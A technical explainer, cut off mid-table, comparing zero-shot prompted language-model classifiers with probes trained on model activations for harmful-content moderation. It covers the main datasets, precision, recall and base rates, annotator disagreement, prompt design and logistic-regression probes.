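# Classifying harmful content with language models: zero-shot prompting compared with probes on model activations

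## What counts as harmful content and how errors are measured

Harmful-content classification means deciding whether a text is abusive, dangerous or otherwise unacceptable under some policy. Websites use it to moderate comments, and companies that run chatbots use it to screen what users type and what the chatbot writes back. Large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it, can do this in two ways.

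An operator can classify a text by giving it to a language model with a question such as "Is this message harmful?" and reading the answer. A model used this way is a prompted classifier, and the set-up is zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples. Alternatively, an engineer can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it reads the text. The model itself stays unchanged. Guard models are an alternative to both methods. They are separate language models that developers have trained further to label text as safe or unsafe.

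### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vectors each layer produces are called activations.

Most current chatbots run on models that process text strictly from left to right, so the activations at a token can't reflect anything that comes after it. In "how to kill a Python process" and "how to kill a person", the activations at "kill" are identical because the text up to that point is the same. They first differ at "Python" and "person". Only the activations at the last token can reflect the whole text.

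Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, describe the activations for one text as a block with three dimensions: the number of layers, the number of tokens and the length of each vector. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, work with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A text of 100 tokens therefore yields about 13 million numbers. Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which of these numbers to use, and Khatri and colleagues keep only the last token's vector at the final layer. A prompted classifier runs through the same layers and then takes one more step, converting its final activations into a word.

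### Kinds of harm and their datasets

Researchers have no common definition of harm. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviews 144 open datasets on language-model safety, with subjects from gender bias to power-seeking. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations with a model. Studies of harm classifiers mostly use data on toxic language, harmful requests or harmful model responses, and a method that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

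Toxic language covers insults, threats and hate speech. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released the largest collection, Civil Comments, with 1.8 million labelled comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Crowd workers rated a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the conversation, and 8% of the comments were rated toxic. The comments come from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Each comment's toxicity score is the share of annotators who rated it toxic, and researchers usually use one half as the cutoff for labelling a comment toxic.

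Borkan and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and many papers call their data simply "Jigsaw". The name is ambiguous, because *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) describes two separate datasets from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. One is Civil Comments and the other is an older set of comments from Wikipedia talk pages. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) use the Wikipedia set under the Jigsaw name and compare it with offensive tweets and hate speech. All three models they prompted did best on the toxic Wikipedia comments. Identifying hate speech also requires judging whether the abuse targets a protected group, and 87% of the hate speech in their data was implicit, without open slurs.

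A harmful request may contain no rude words, as when someone politely asks how to make methamphetamine. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes AdvBench as a list of 520 harmful instructions and HarmBench as a set of harmful requests sorted into seven categories by subject and four by function. Both are meant to test whether a chatbot complies. They contain only harmful requests, so they can be used to measure how often a classifier misses harmful content but not how often it flags harmless content.

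The ToxicChat dataset covers content that falls between toxic language and harmful requests. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that real users had typed into a demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, except those that scored lowest on Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, which were marked harmless automatically. In a trial, this shortcut would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts. In the final dataset, 7.1% of prompts were toxic, including jailbreaks, which hide a harmful aim inside innocent-looking text to get past a chatbot's refusals.

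Lin and colleagues also found that the older data help little with ToxicChat. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on Jigsaw comments, and it caught 19% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts and 5% of its jailbreaks. The same model trained on ToxicChat caught 69% and 84%.

Harmful responses are harder to label because a response makes sense only alongside the question that led to it. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pairs provocative questions with answers from a small chatbot. More than 70 crowd workers produced 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, judging each pair as a whole. A pair with a dangerous question is therefore labeled safe if the answer defuses it, so a classifier needs to see the answer as well as the question to recover these labels.

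*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) also began with conversation-level labels. The dataset has 34,248 samples, and its 12 human annotators could mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution". If the annotators voted a conversation unsafe, the prompt received that label, and a jury of three language models classified the response as harmful or merely a refusal.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives each of the 92,000 examples in its WildGuardMix dataset up to three separate labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Most of the training labels are based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and, for prompts from real users, on OpenAI's moderation tool. Three people labelled each prompt-response pair in the test set.

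Other datasets measure false alarms, using harmless texts that share words or form with harmful ones. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 such prompts by hand, in ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning ("to execute a plan"), and another puts violence in a safe setting such as a video game. They added 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, most of them small edits of the safe ones, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". OR-Bench is a larger collection with the same purpose.

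### Precision, recall and the other measures

Both prompted classifiers and probes can give each text a score instead of a yes or no. The operator then picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. The table of invented data below sorts 1,000 texts by score, and 100 of them are harmful.

| Score | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 55 | 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 25 | 36 |
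| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15 | 180 |
| below 0.2 | 5 | 675 |
| **Total** | **100** | **900** |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 80 harmful texts and 45 harmless ones. Four measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
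- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it comes to 71%.

Plain accuracy is of little use for rare harms. This classifier gets 93.5% of the texts right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 90%.

Opposite failures can produce similarly low F1 scores. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 20.6% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 11.6% for HateBERT, a model trained to spot abusive language. The moderation tool had a precision of 84% and a recall of 12%, so most of its flags were correct but it missed 88% of the toxic prompts. HateBERT caught 77% of the toxic prompts, but only 6% of its flags were correct. F1 also depends on details that papers do not always give. Meyoyan and Del Corro list OpenAI's tool at 12.1%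 on WildGuardMix and 61.4% on ToxicChat, the latter three times the figure of Lin and colleagues. The gap on ToxicChat could be due to a different threshold or version of the tool.

Two further measures don't fix the threshold at 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means a perfect ordering. For the table, it is about 0.94 if ties within a row count as half. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful texts the classifier catches when the threshold is set so that it flags 1% of harmless texts. Here that is 9 out of 900, which puts the threshold at 0.9 and recall at 55%. The classifier misses 45% of harmful texts at this threshold despite its high AUROC, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much for any operator to use.

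### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 texts are harmful and that nothing about the classifier has changed. With the threshold at 0.5 it still catches 80% of the harmful texts, which is now 8. It still flags 5% of the harmless ones, which is now about 50 out of 990. Precision drops from 64% to 14%, and F1 from 71% to 24%. For a base rate b, meaning the share of all incoming texts that are harmful, the rule is:

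precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC do not change with b, the proportion of texts that are harmful, as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless text stay the same.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser observed this effect in real data. They had LLaMA-3-8B, another Meta model, classify Wikipedia comments one at a time, with a definition of toxicity and four examples in the prompt. Its precision was 76% on a sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, but 28% on the full set, where 11% of the comments are toxic. On both sets, recall was 98% and the false-positive rate works out to about 30%.

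F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare because they depend on the share of examples labeled harmful. In BeaverTails, 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 71%. At ToxicChat's base rate of 7.1%, the same classifier would score 13%.

### Disagreement between annotators

All of these measures treat the labels as correct, but annotators often disagree about them. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of American raters judge the same 25,500 Civil Comments: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control group that was neither. On a four-point scale, the average rating of each of the first two groups differed from the control group's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. The differences ran in both directions, so none of the groups was simply stricter. Of the comments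 with large disagreement, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no disagreement. The researchers deliberately included many comments about these groups, so 12% is probably too high for ordinary comments. Ratings for threats and profanity hardly differed (under 1% of comments), which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how broad the word "toxic" is.

Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when one label is rare. ToxicChat's annotators agreed on 96% of a trial batch, compared with 82% for BeaverTails and 74% for Aegis 2.0. But only 7% of ToxicChat's batch was toxic, and two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree 87% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning complete agreement. If the published percentages are averages over pairs of annotators, kappa is roughly 0.7 for ToxicChat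 and 0.6 for BeaverTails. For WildGuardMix's test set, Rao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful responses.

Wrong labels limit the score that any method can reach, and the limit is lower when harm is rare. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 100 harmful texts in the table. If annotators had mistakenly marked 2% of the harmless texts as harmful, 118 texts would be labeled harmful, and the classifier's measured recall would be 85%. Majority votes among several annotators reduce these mistakes, but they do not help where people really disagree about what is toxic.

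The source of the labels affects the comparison between the two methods. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn the annotators' habits, which raises its score if the same annotators labelled the test data. A zero-shot prompted classifier has only the wording of its prompt to guide it, so it loses points wherever the annotators interpreted "harmful" differently. Labels from language models can instead favour prompted models that judge as the labelling model does. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three-model jury for Aegis 2.0's response labels partly by how well its verdicts matched those of WildGuard, the guard model that Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix. A high score on those labels may therefore partly measure agreement with another classifier.

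## How a prompted model classifies text, and how well open models do it

The results of a prompted classifier depend on the wording of the prompt and on how the operator reads the model's output.

### What the prompt contains

A simple zero-shot prompt might look like this:

> Decide whether the message below is harmful. A message is harmful if it threatens or demeans someone, or asks for help with a serious crime. If you are unsure, answer No. Answer with one word, Yes or No.
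>
> Message: [text]

The prompt contains the task, a definition of harm, a rule for doubtful cases and the required answer format. Software replaces "[text]" with each new message and leaves the rest unchanged.

Published prompts vary a good deal. Ghorbanpour and Fraser add four labelled examples to their definition, which makes the prompt few-shot, and tell the model to answer "no" if unsure. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, give no definition. They tell the model to act as a content-safety moderator, list the allowed labels and tell it to choose one even when uncertain. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, tried much longer prompts called codebooks, which contain definitions, explicit rules and examples of clear and borderline cases, much like the instructions researchers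 give to human annotators.

### Three ways to read the answer

After processing the prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Its probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's logit.

In the most common method, the model writes an answer and software searches it for "Yes" or "No". Researchers usually have the model pick the most probable token at each step, so a given text gets the same verdict every time.

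An operator can also ignore the written answer and calculate a score, logit("Yes") − logit("No"). The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability of "Yes" if "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers. The table shows invented logits for four texts. It includes the token "I" because refusals often begin with it, as in "I can't help with that."

| Text | "Yes" | "No" | "I" | Generated word | Score | Converted score |
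|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Open threat | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Veiled insult | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 | No | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Friendly greeting | −1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | No | −6.0 | 0.002 |
| Request for a drug recipe | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | I | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The model generates the same word for the veiled insult and the greeting, but their scores are far apart. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0 to −1, the classifier catches the insult and still passes the greeting. An operator who has only the word has to reword the prompt instead, without knowing in advance how many verdicts will change. AUROC and recall at 1% false positives also require a score. The converted score is not a reliable probability of harm, so a value of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of such texts are harmful.

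The drug request shows how refusals can interfere with classification. Developers train chatbots to turn down dangerous requests, and a model may do so even when the operator only wants the request classified. If the three tokens in the table were the only ones possible, "I" would have a probability of 71%, and the software would find neither "Yes" nor "No" in the answer. The score still indicates harm, but it is based only on "Yes" and "No", which share the remaining 29%.

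A third method avoids refusals by comparing two continuations written in advance by the operator, such as "This message is harmful" and "This message is harmless". The model computes the probability of each token in both sentences, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a total for each sentence. Suppose, for the drug request, the shared opening contributes −3.0, "harmful" adds −0.4 and "harmless" adds −1.9. The totals are −3.4 and −4.9, and the score is the difference, 1.5. The model can't refuse because it writes nothing, and a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of "This message is" anyway. The two continuations should have about the same number of tokens, because every extra token lowers the total.

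Both kinds of score require the model's token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) can read. But most of the tests below use the generated word instead, so they give one precision figure and one recall figure for each prompt.

The studies rarely report how often models refuse. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested three small models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences about hate speech. Across 36 combinations of model and prompt, or about 134,000 classifications, only one answer was unusable, because of a misspelling. Refusals may be more common when the texts to classify are detailed requests for dangerous information. Maggini and colleagues counted unreadable answers as errors and dropped Mistral-7B because most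 of its answers didn't follow the required format. If researchers leave such answers out instead, a model that refuses to classify the worst texts can appear better than it is.

### Early results with GPT-2

Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, tried a different comparison on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. They measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to the text after an instruction to write a text containing toxic content, and again after the opposite instruction. They labelled the text toxic if it was more probable after the first instruction.

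On three collections of social media posts, this method had a macro F1 between 0.48 and 0.54. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, and random guessing scored 0.50. Asking GPT-2 a yes-or-no question did about as well, at 0.50 to 0.55. The first method improved to between 0.57 and 0.60 when Wang and Chang added unlabelled posts from the same source to the prompt, but on one dataset a simple list of bad words reached 0.65. Wording had a large effect on the yes-or-no question, which on another dataset scored 0.55 when it asked about "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" and 0.35 when it listed six adjectives such as "rude" and "hateful".

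Unlike current chatbots, GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so these scores are a poor guide to how well prompting works now.

### Precision and recall of three open models

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Meta's LLaMA-3, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Mistral AI's Mistral. Each model classified the sentences one at a time. The table gives results for the full datasets and for balanced samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and the share of sentences each model flagged.

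| Dataset (share harmful) | Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, balanced | Recall, balanced |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech (38%) | LLaMA-3 | 48% | 89% | 60% | 61% | 92% |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 59% | 71% | 31% | 72% | 79% |
| | Mistral | 49% | 90% | 58% | 62% | 93% |
| Offensive tweets (33%) | LLaMA-3 | 43% | 89% | 58% | 60% | 87% |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 55% | 77% | 32% | 70% | 73% |
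| | Mistral | 48% | 84% | 46% | 64% | 81% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments (11%) | LLaMA-3 | 28% | 98% | 30% | 76% | 98% |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 47% | 94% | 13% | 88% | 93% |
| | Mistral | 29% | 97% | 30% | 77% | 97% |

Ghorbanpour and Fraser summarise these results by saying that recall is often above 85% and precision is often below 30%. On the full datasets, recall is above 85% in six of the nine results, but precision is below 30% in only two, for LLaMA-3 and Mistral on Wikipedia comments. Precision is about 60% or higher on all the balanced samples.

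The low precision on Wikipedia comments is due to how few of them are harmful, since all three models had their lowest false-positive rates on this dataset. They flagged a larger share of the harmless texts in the other two datasets even though the prompts told them to answer "no" when unsure, so such an instruction doesn't reliably prevent over-flagging.

Qwen-2.5 is the exception to the pattern of high recall and many false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, it made fewer than half as many false alarms as the other two models and lost only three or four points of recall. On hate speech, its false-positive rate was about half that of LLaMA-3, but it missed 29% of the hateful texts, while LLaMA-3 missed 11%. All three models have F1 scores between 62% and 64% on this dataset. LLaMA-3 might match Qwen-2.5 with a stricter threshold, but we can't tell from the generated words alone.

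Most of the harm that Qwen-2.5 missed was implicit. On the balanced samples it caught 87% of openly offensive tweets but 59% of implicitly offensive ones, while LLaMA-3 caught 94% and 81%. This gap helps explain why Qwen-2.5's recall on hate speech in the table rises from 71% on the full dataset to 79% on the balanced sample, even though removing harmless sentences should leave recall unchanged. In the full dataset, 87% of the harmful sentences are implicit, while the balanced figures fit a sample in which half are.

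### Long inputs

Running a model once per sentence takes a lot of compute for long documents, so Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave the models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They drew the sentences at random from the same datasets. The lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, with some of up to 30,000 tokens for Qwen-2.5 and Mistral. Between 5% and 50% of each list was harmful, and they repeated each setting 128 times.

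The models had lower recall on lists than on single sentences. But the share of sentences they flagged was closer to the true share, and precision was sometimes higher on lists of up to 1,500 tokens. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful but not identify which ones.

When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both precision and recall fell. The lower base rate can't explain the fall in recall, so the extra text must have made the harmful sentences harder to find. The models also generally found more harmful sentences at the beginning of a list than at the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. Random lists lack the flow of a real discussion, so these effects may be larger or smaller in practice. Still, splitting a long document into sentences is likely to catch more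 of the harm in it, though it takes more compute and raises more false alarms.

### Swearing as a misleading cue

Ye and colleagues tested whether models mistake swearing for hate. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B), two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a Japanese conference in March 2026 without peer review.

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues edited sentences from HateCheck. Adding a general swear word to the end of harmless sentences caused many more false alarms, especially in larger models, but barely changed how the models classified hateful sentences. Hiding the swear words in harmless sentences reduced false alarms and often brought accuracy close to 100%. The models also missed more hateful sentences when the swear words were hidden, but this is weaker evidence because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the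 hidden word was sometimes what made the sentence hateful.

They also used REACT, a multilingual dataset that labels hate and profanity separately. The table shows averages over five combinations of language and target group. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a two- or three-sentence explanation before its verdict, and "examples" means the prompt contained labelled examples.

| Model | Prompt | Recall, hate without swearing | Recall, hate with swearing | False-positive rate, harmless swearing |
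|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | zero-shot | 57% | 81% | 8% |
| | reasoning | 69% | 89% | 17% |
| | examples | 84% | 95% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 8B | zero-shot | 64% | 80% | 12% |
| | reasoning | 65% | 85% | 22% |
| | examples | 85% | 95% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 14B | zero-shot | 74% | 90% | 23% |
| | reasoning | 68% | 87% | 21% |
| | examples | 80% | 95% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | zero-shot | 77% | 96% | 17% |
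| | reasoning | 53% | 73% | 11% |
| | examples | 79% | 99% | 25% |

On REACT, with the zero-shot prompt, the models flagged 2% to 3% of harmless texts without swearing and 8% to 23% of those with swearing. They missed 23% to 43% of the hate that contained no swearing. Prompted models therefore do not always over-flag. Missed hate was the larger problem on REACT, while false alarms were the larger problem on Ghorbanpour and Fraser's English data. The two studies used different languages, prompts and models, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

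Ye and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, and found that edits to the swear words in HateCheck affected it less than they affected the prompted models. But on REACT, Llama Guard 3 flagged 23% of harmless texts with swearing, as many as the worst zero-shot model.

### Definitions of hate speech

When the prompt has no definition, the model relies on whatever notion of hate speech it acquired in training. *Which definition of hate speech* (Xiong, 2026), another bachelor's thesis, examined this default in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Both models separated hateful from harmless text with high accuracy and were good at identifying the group under attack. They failed on dominance, a criterion concerning the social standing of the groups involved, labelling almost all hostile speech as dominating. Xiong concludes that the models apply such criteria too broadly to be reliable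 for detailed analysis without further guidance.

Bateni's error counts also suggest that the models apply the label "hateful" too broadly. Averaged over all 36 combinations, the models wrongly flagged 32% of HateCheck's harmless sentences and missed only 4% of the hateful ones. They did worst on abuse aimed at an individual, which is not hate speech under HateCheck's definition, and labelled only 23% of these sentences correctly. On sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, they were right 39% of the time. Precision was still 87%, because 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful. At ToxicChat's base rate of 7.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

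*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* compares the ratings of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with those of human annotators. It reports strong agreement on whether a text insults or humiliates someone, but the models' ratings of hate speech ran in the opposite direction to the annotators'. Since all the models showed the same reversal, it might be due to how the rating scales were set up.

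One remedy is to put the intended definition in the prompt. Bateni tried HateCheck's own definition and a version broken down into criteria such as target group and likely consequences. The table shows macro F1 for some of the prompts.

| Prompt | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot, no definition | 75.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Zero-shot, HateCheck's definition | 82.5% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
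| Zero-shot, definition as criteria | 82.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
| Eight random examples, no definition | 77.8% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Eight random examples, HateCheck's definition | 78.5% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Eight most similar examples, no definition | 87.7% | 91.2% | 94.3% |

A definition helped only Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, and only when the prompt had no examples. Otherwise it made no significant difference or lowered the score. Larger models show a similar pattern. According to Bateni's summary of *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both did best on HateCheck without a definition, at 84.8% and 78.6%. One possible reason is that Llama-3's training data included HateCheck, in which case a definition would add little.

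Models do still respond to definitions. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) collected definitions from dictionaries, laws, research papers, Wikipedia and online platforms, and found that the answers of three open models changed with the complexity of the definition. An operator who adds a definition should therefore expect different classifications, and has to check on labelled data whether they are better.

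*xList-Hate* (2026) proposes replacing the single question with a checklist of narrower yes-or-no questions. The model answers each one, and a small decision tree combines the answers into a verdict, so people can see which answers led to a flag.

### Examples and reasoning

Labelled examples improved results more often than definitions did, but the size of the improvement depended on which examples the prompt contained. In Bateni's tests without a definition, eight random examples raised macro F1 by 0.7 to 3.8 points, while the eight examples most similar to each text raised it by 8 to 14 points. Much of the larger gain is probably because many HateCheck sentences were built from the same templates. For "I hate women", the most similar hateful example was "I despise women". Real comments rarely have such close matches, and Bateni warns that the result may not carry over to other data.

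On REACT, examples raised recall for all four models, with the largest gains for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B on hate without swearing. They also raised the false-positive rate on harmless swearing for every model except Qwen 3 14B, whose rate fell. For the other three models, adding examples partly had the same effect as lowering the threshold.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) puts many more examples in the prompt. With 128 examples, LLaMA-3-8B had an F1 of 97.1% on TextDetox, a balanced set of comments selected from Jigsaw data. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test, a LLaMA-3 model of the same size had an F1 of 86% on balanced Jigsaw data with four examples. The extra examples may explain some of the difference, but TextDetox's creators also screened its comments by hand, which removes some of the doubtful labels.

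Models that score well on such benchmarks can do worse on ordinary posts. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B with 48 examples on a broader task that counted toxicity, spam and negative sentiment as harmful. F1 was 88.7% on the benchmarks and 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. It rose to 87.5% on the Mastodon posts when they took the examples from Mastodon and added a written reason for each label. An operator who wants this improvement has to label some of their own data, which removes part of prompting's advantage over a trained classifier.

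Asking the model to reason before it answers has had mixed results. On REACT, reasoning made Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B flag more texts, which raised recall but also caused more false alarms on harmless swearing. Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 flagged fewer texts when they reasoned. Gemma's recall on hate without swearing fell from 77% to 53%, while its false alarms on harmless swearing fell only from 17% to 11%. The prompt told the models to check for profanity before deciding about hate, so the results may reflect that instruction as much as the reasoning. Maggini and colleagues found that codebooks generally worked better than step-by-step reasoning, although their tasks were mostly about political news and the "harmful" texts were tweets about COVID-19.

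Maggini and colleagues also found that prompting often did worse than fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples of the task. For harmful tweets, the best results came from fine-tuned encoders, small models that read a whole text at once and don't generate text. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) reports that in eight languages other than English, both zero-shot and few-shot prompting did worse than fine-tuned encoders on most of the real-world hate speech test sets.

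## How a probe is trained, and how well it does on held-out data

Unlike a zero-shot prompt, a probe needs labelled examples. The engineer trains it on some of them and tests it on held-out data, which are labelled texts from the same source that were not used in training.

### From labelled text to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each labelled text through the model.
2. Store the activations of one layer, which form one vector per token.
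3. Reduce these vectors to a single vector, h. Engineers call this step pooling.
4. Fit a classifier that estimates from h how likely the text is to be harmful.

Some researchers also put the classification question to the model along with the text (prompted probing), but the steps stay the same.

The standard classifier is logistic regression, which computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w contains one weight for every number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. Adding the constant b shifts this sum up or down and gives the total z. The sigmoid of z is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same formula that converts a prompted classifier's score.

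Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers per token, and one layer produced these for a short insult:

| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| You | (0.0, 1.0, 0.2) |
| are | (0.2, 0.6, 0.0) |
| an | (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) |
| idiot | (2.0, 0.4, 1.2) |

Take a probe with weights w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −1.0 that uses only the last token. The total is 1.5 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the text. Other ways of pooling give a different h and a different result:

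| Pooling | h | Total | p |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last token | (2.0, 0.4, 1.2) | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Mean over tokens | (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Maximum of each number | (2.0, 1.0, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Attention-weighted mean | (0.95, 0.62, 0.59) | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The mean dilutes the insult because three of the four tokens are harmless. Engineers train a real probe with the same pooling they use later, so its weights would be different and would partly make up for the dilution. The maximum can mix numbers from different tokens. Here, the 1.0 comes from "You" and the other two numbers come from "idiot". An engineer can avoid this by scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score, here 2.2.

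An attention-weighted mean gives some tokens more influence than others, and the probe learns which. In the version that Meyoyan and Del Corro use, a second set of weights, u, gives each token a score of tanh(u·h), between −1 and 1. The token's share of the mean is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. With u = (1, 0, 0), the shares in the example are 17%, 20%, 20% and 43%. Because the scores are limited, no token can count more than e², or about 7.4, times as much as another, so one token in a text of 100 can't make up more than about 7% of the mean. This is a drawback when a long, otherwise harmless document contains one harmful sentence.

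In logistic regression, training finds the weights that minimise a total penalty. Each harmful text adds −log(p) and each harmless text adds −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes add the most. The simplest training method adjusts w after each text by a small multiple of (label − p) × h, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For the mean-pooled insult, p is 0.35, so label − p is 0.65. If the multiple is 1, the new weights are (1.89, −0.55, 0.76), b becomes −0.35, and p for the same text rises to 0.67. Most engineers also add a penalty on large weights to reduce the probe's reliance on patterns that occur only by chance in the training texts.

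A few hundred labelled texts can be enough to train a usable probe. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) trained their classifier on random samples of WildGuardMix and averaged its F1 over eight benchmarks of harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82.7% with 100 training examples, 86.2% with 1,000 and 88.1% with the full training set. On three other models of about the same size, moving from 100 examples to the full set added between 4.5 and 7.8 points, and on two of them most of that gain came from the first 1,000 examples.

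### What "linearly separable" means

Two groups of texts are linearly separable if some choice of w and b gives every harmful text a positive total and every harmless text a negative one. Geometrically, a flat surface divides the two groups. Researchers often use the phrase more loosely to mean that a linear probe makes few mistakes.

Perfect separation of the training texts is weak evidence that a probe works. When each activation has more numbers than there are training texts, there is almost always a w and b that separate the texts perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained each of its toxicity probes on 500 texts, while even a small language model has over a thousand numbers in each activation. Accuracy on held-out texts is therefore needed to show that a probe has found a pattern that holds beyond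 its training examples.

A good linear probe does not identify a unique "harm direction" inside the model. Wehner and Fritz trained several probes on separate samples of the same data, and the weight vectors had low cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in quite different directions. Many directions can separate the same two groups. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies harm in the dataset, such as topic or writing style. Even if a probe can read harm from the activations, the model may not use that information when it writes a reply.

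Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information exists in the activations "in linearly separable form", but their experiment doesn't test this. Their classifier is a six-layer network with non-linear functions between the layers, so it can learn curved boundaries. They report 12.6 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list imply about 13.9 million. A linear probe on the same 4,096 numbers would have 4,097 parameters.

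Other results suggest that the extra flexibility often matters little when the input is the same. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small non-linear network on four models, again averaging F1 over the eight benchmarks:

| Classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 84.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
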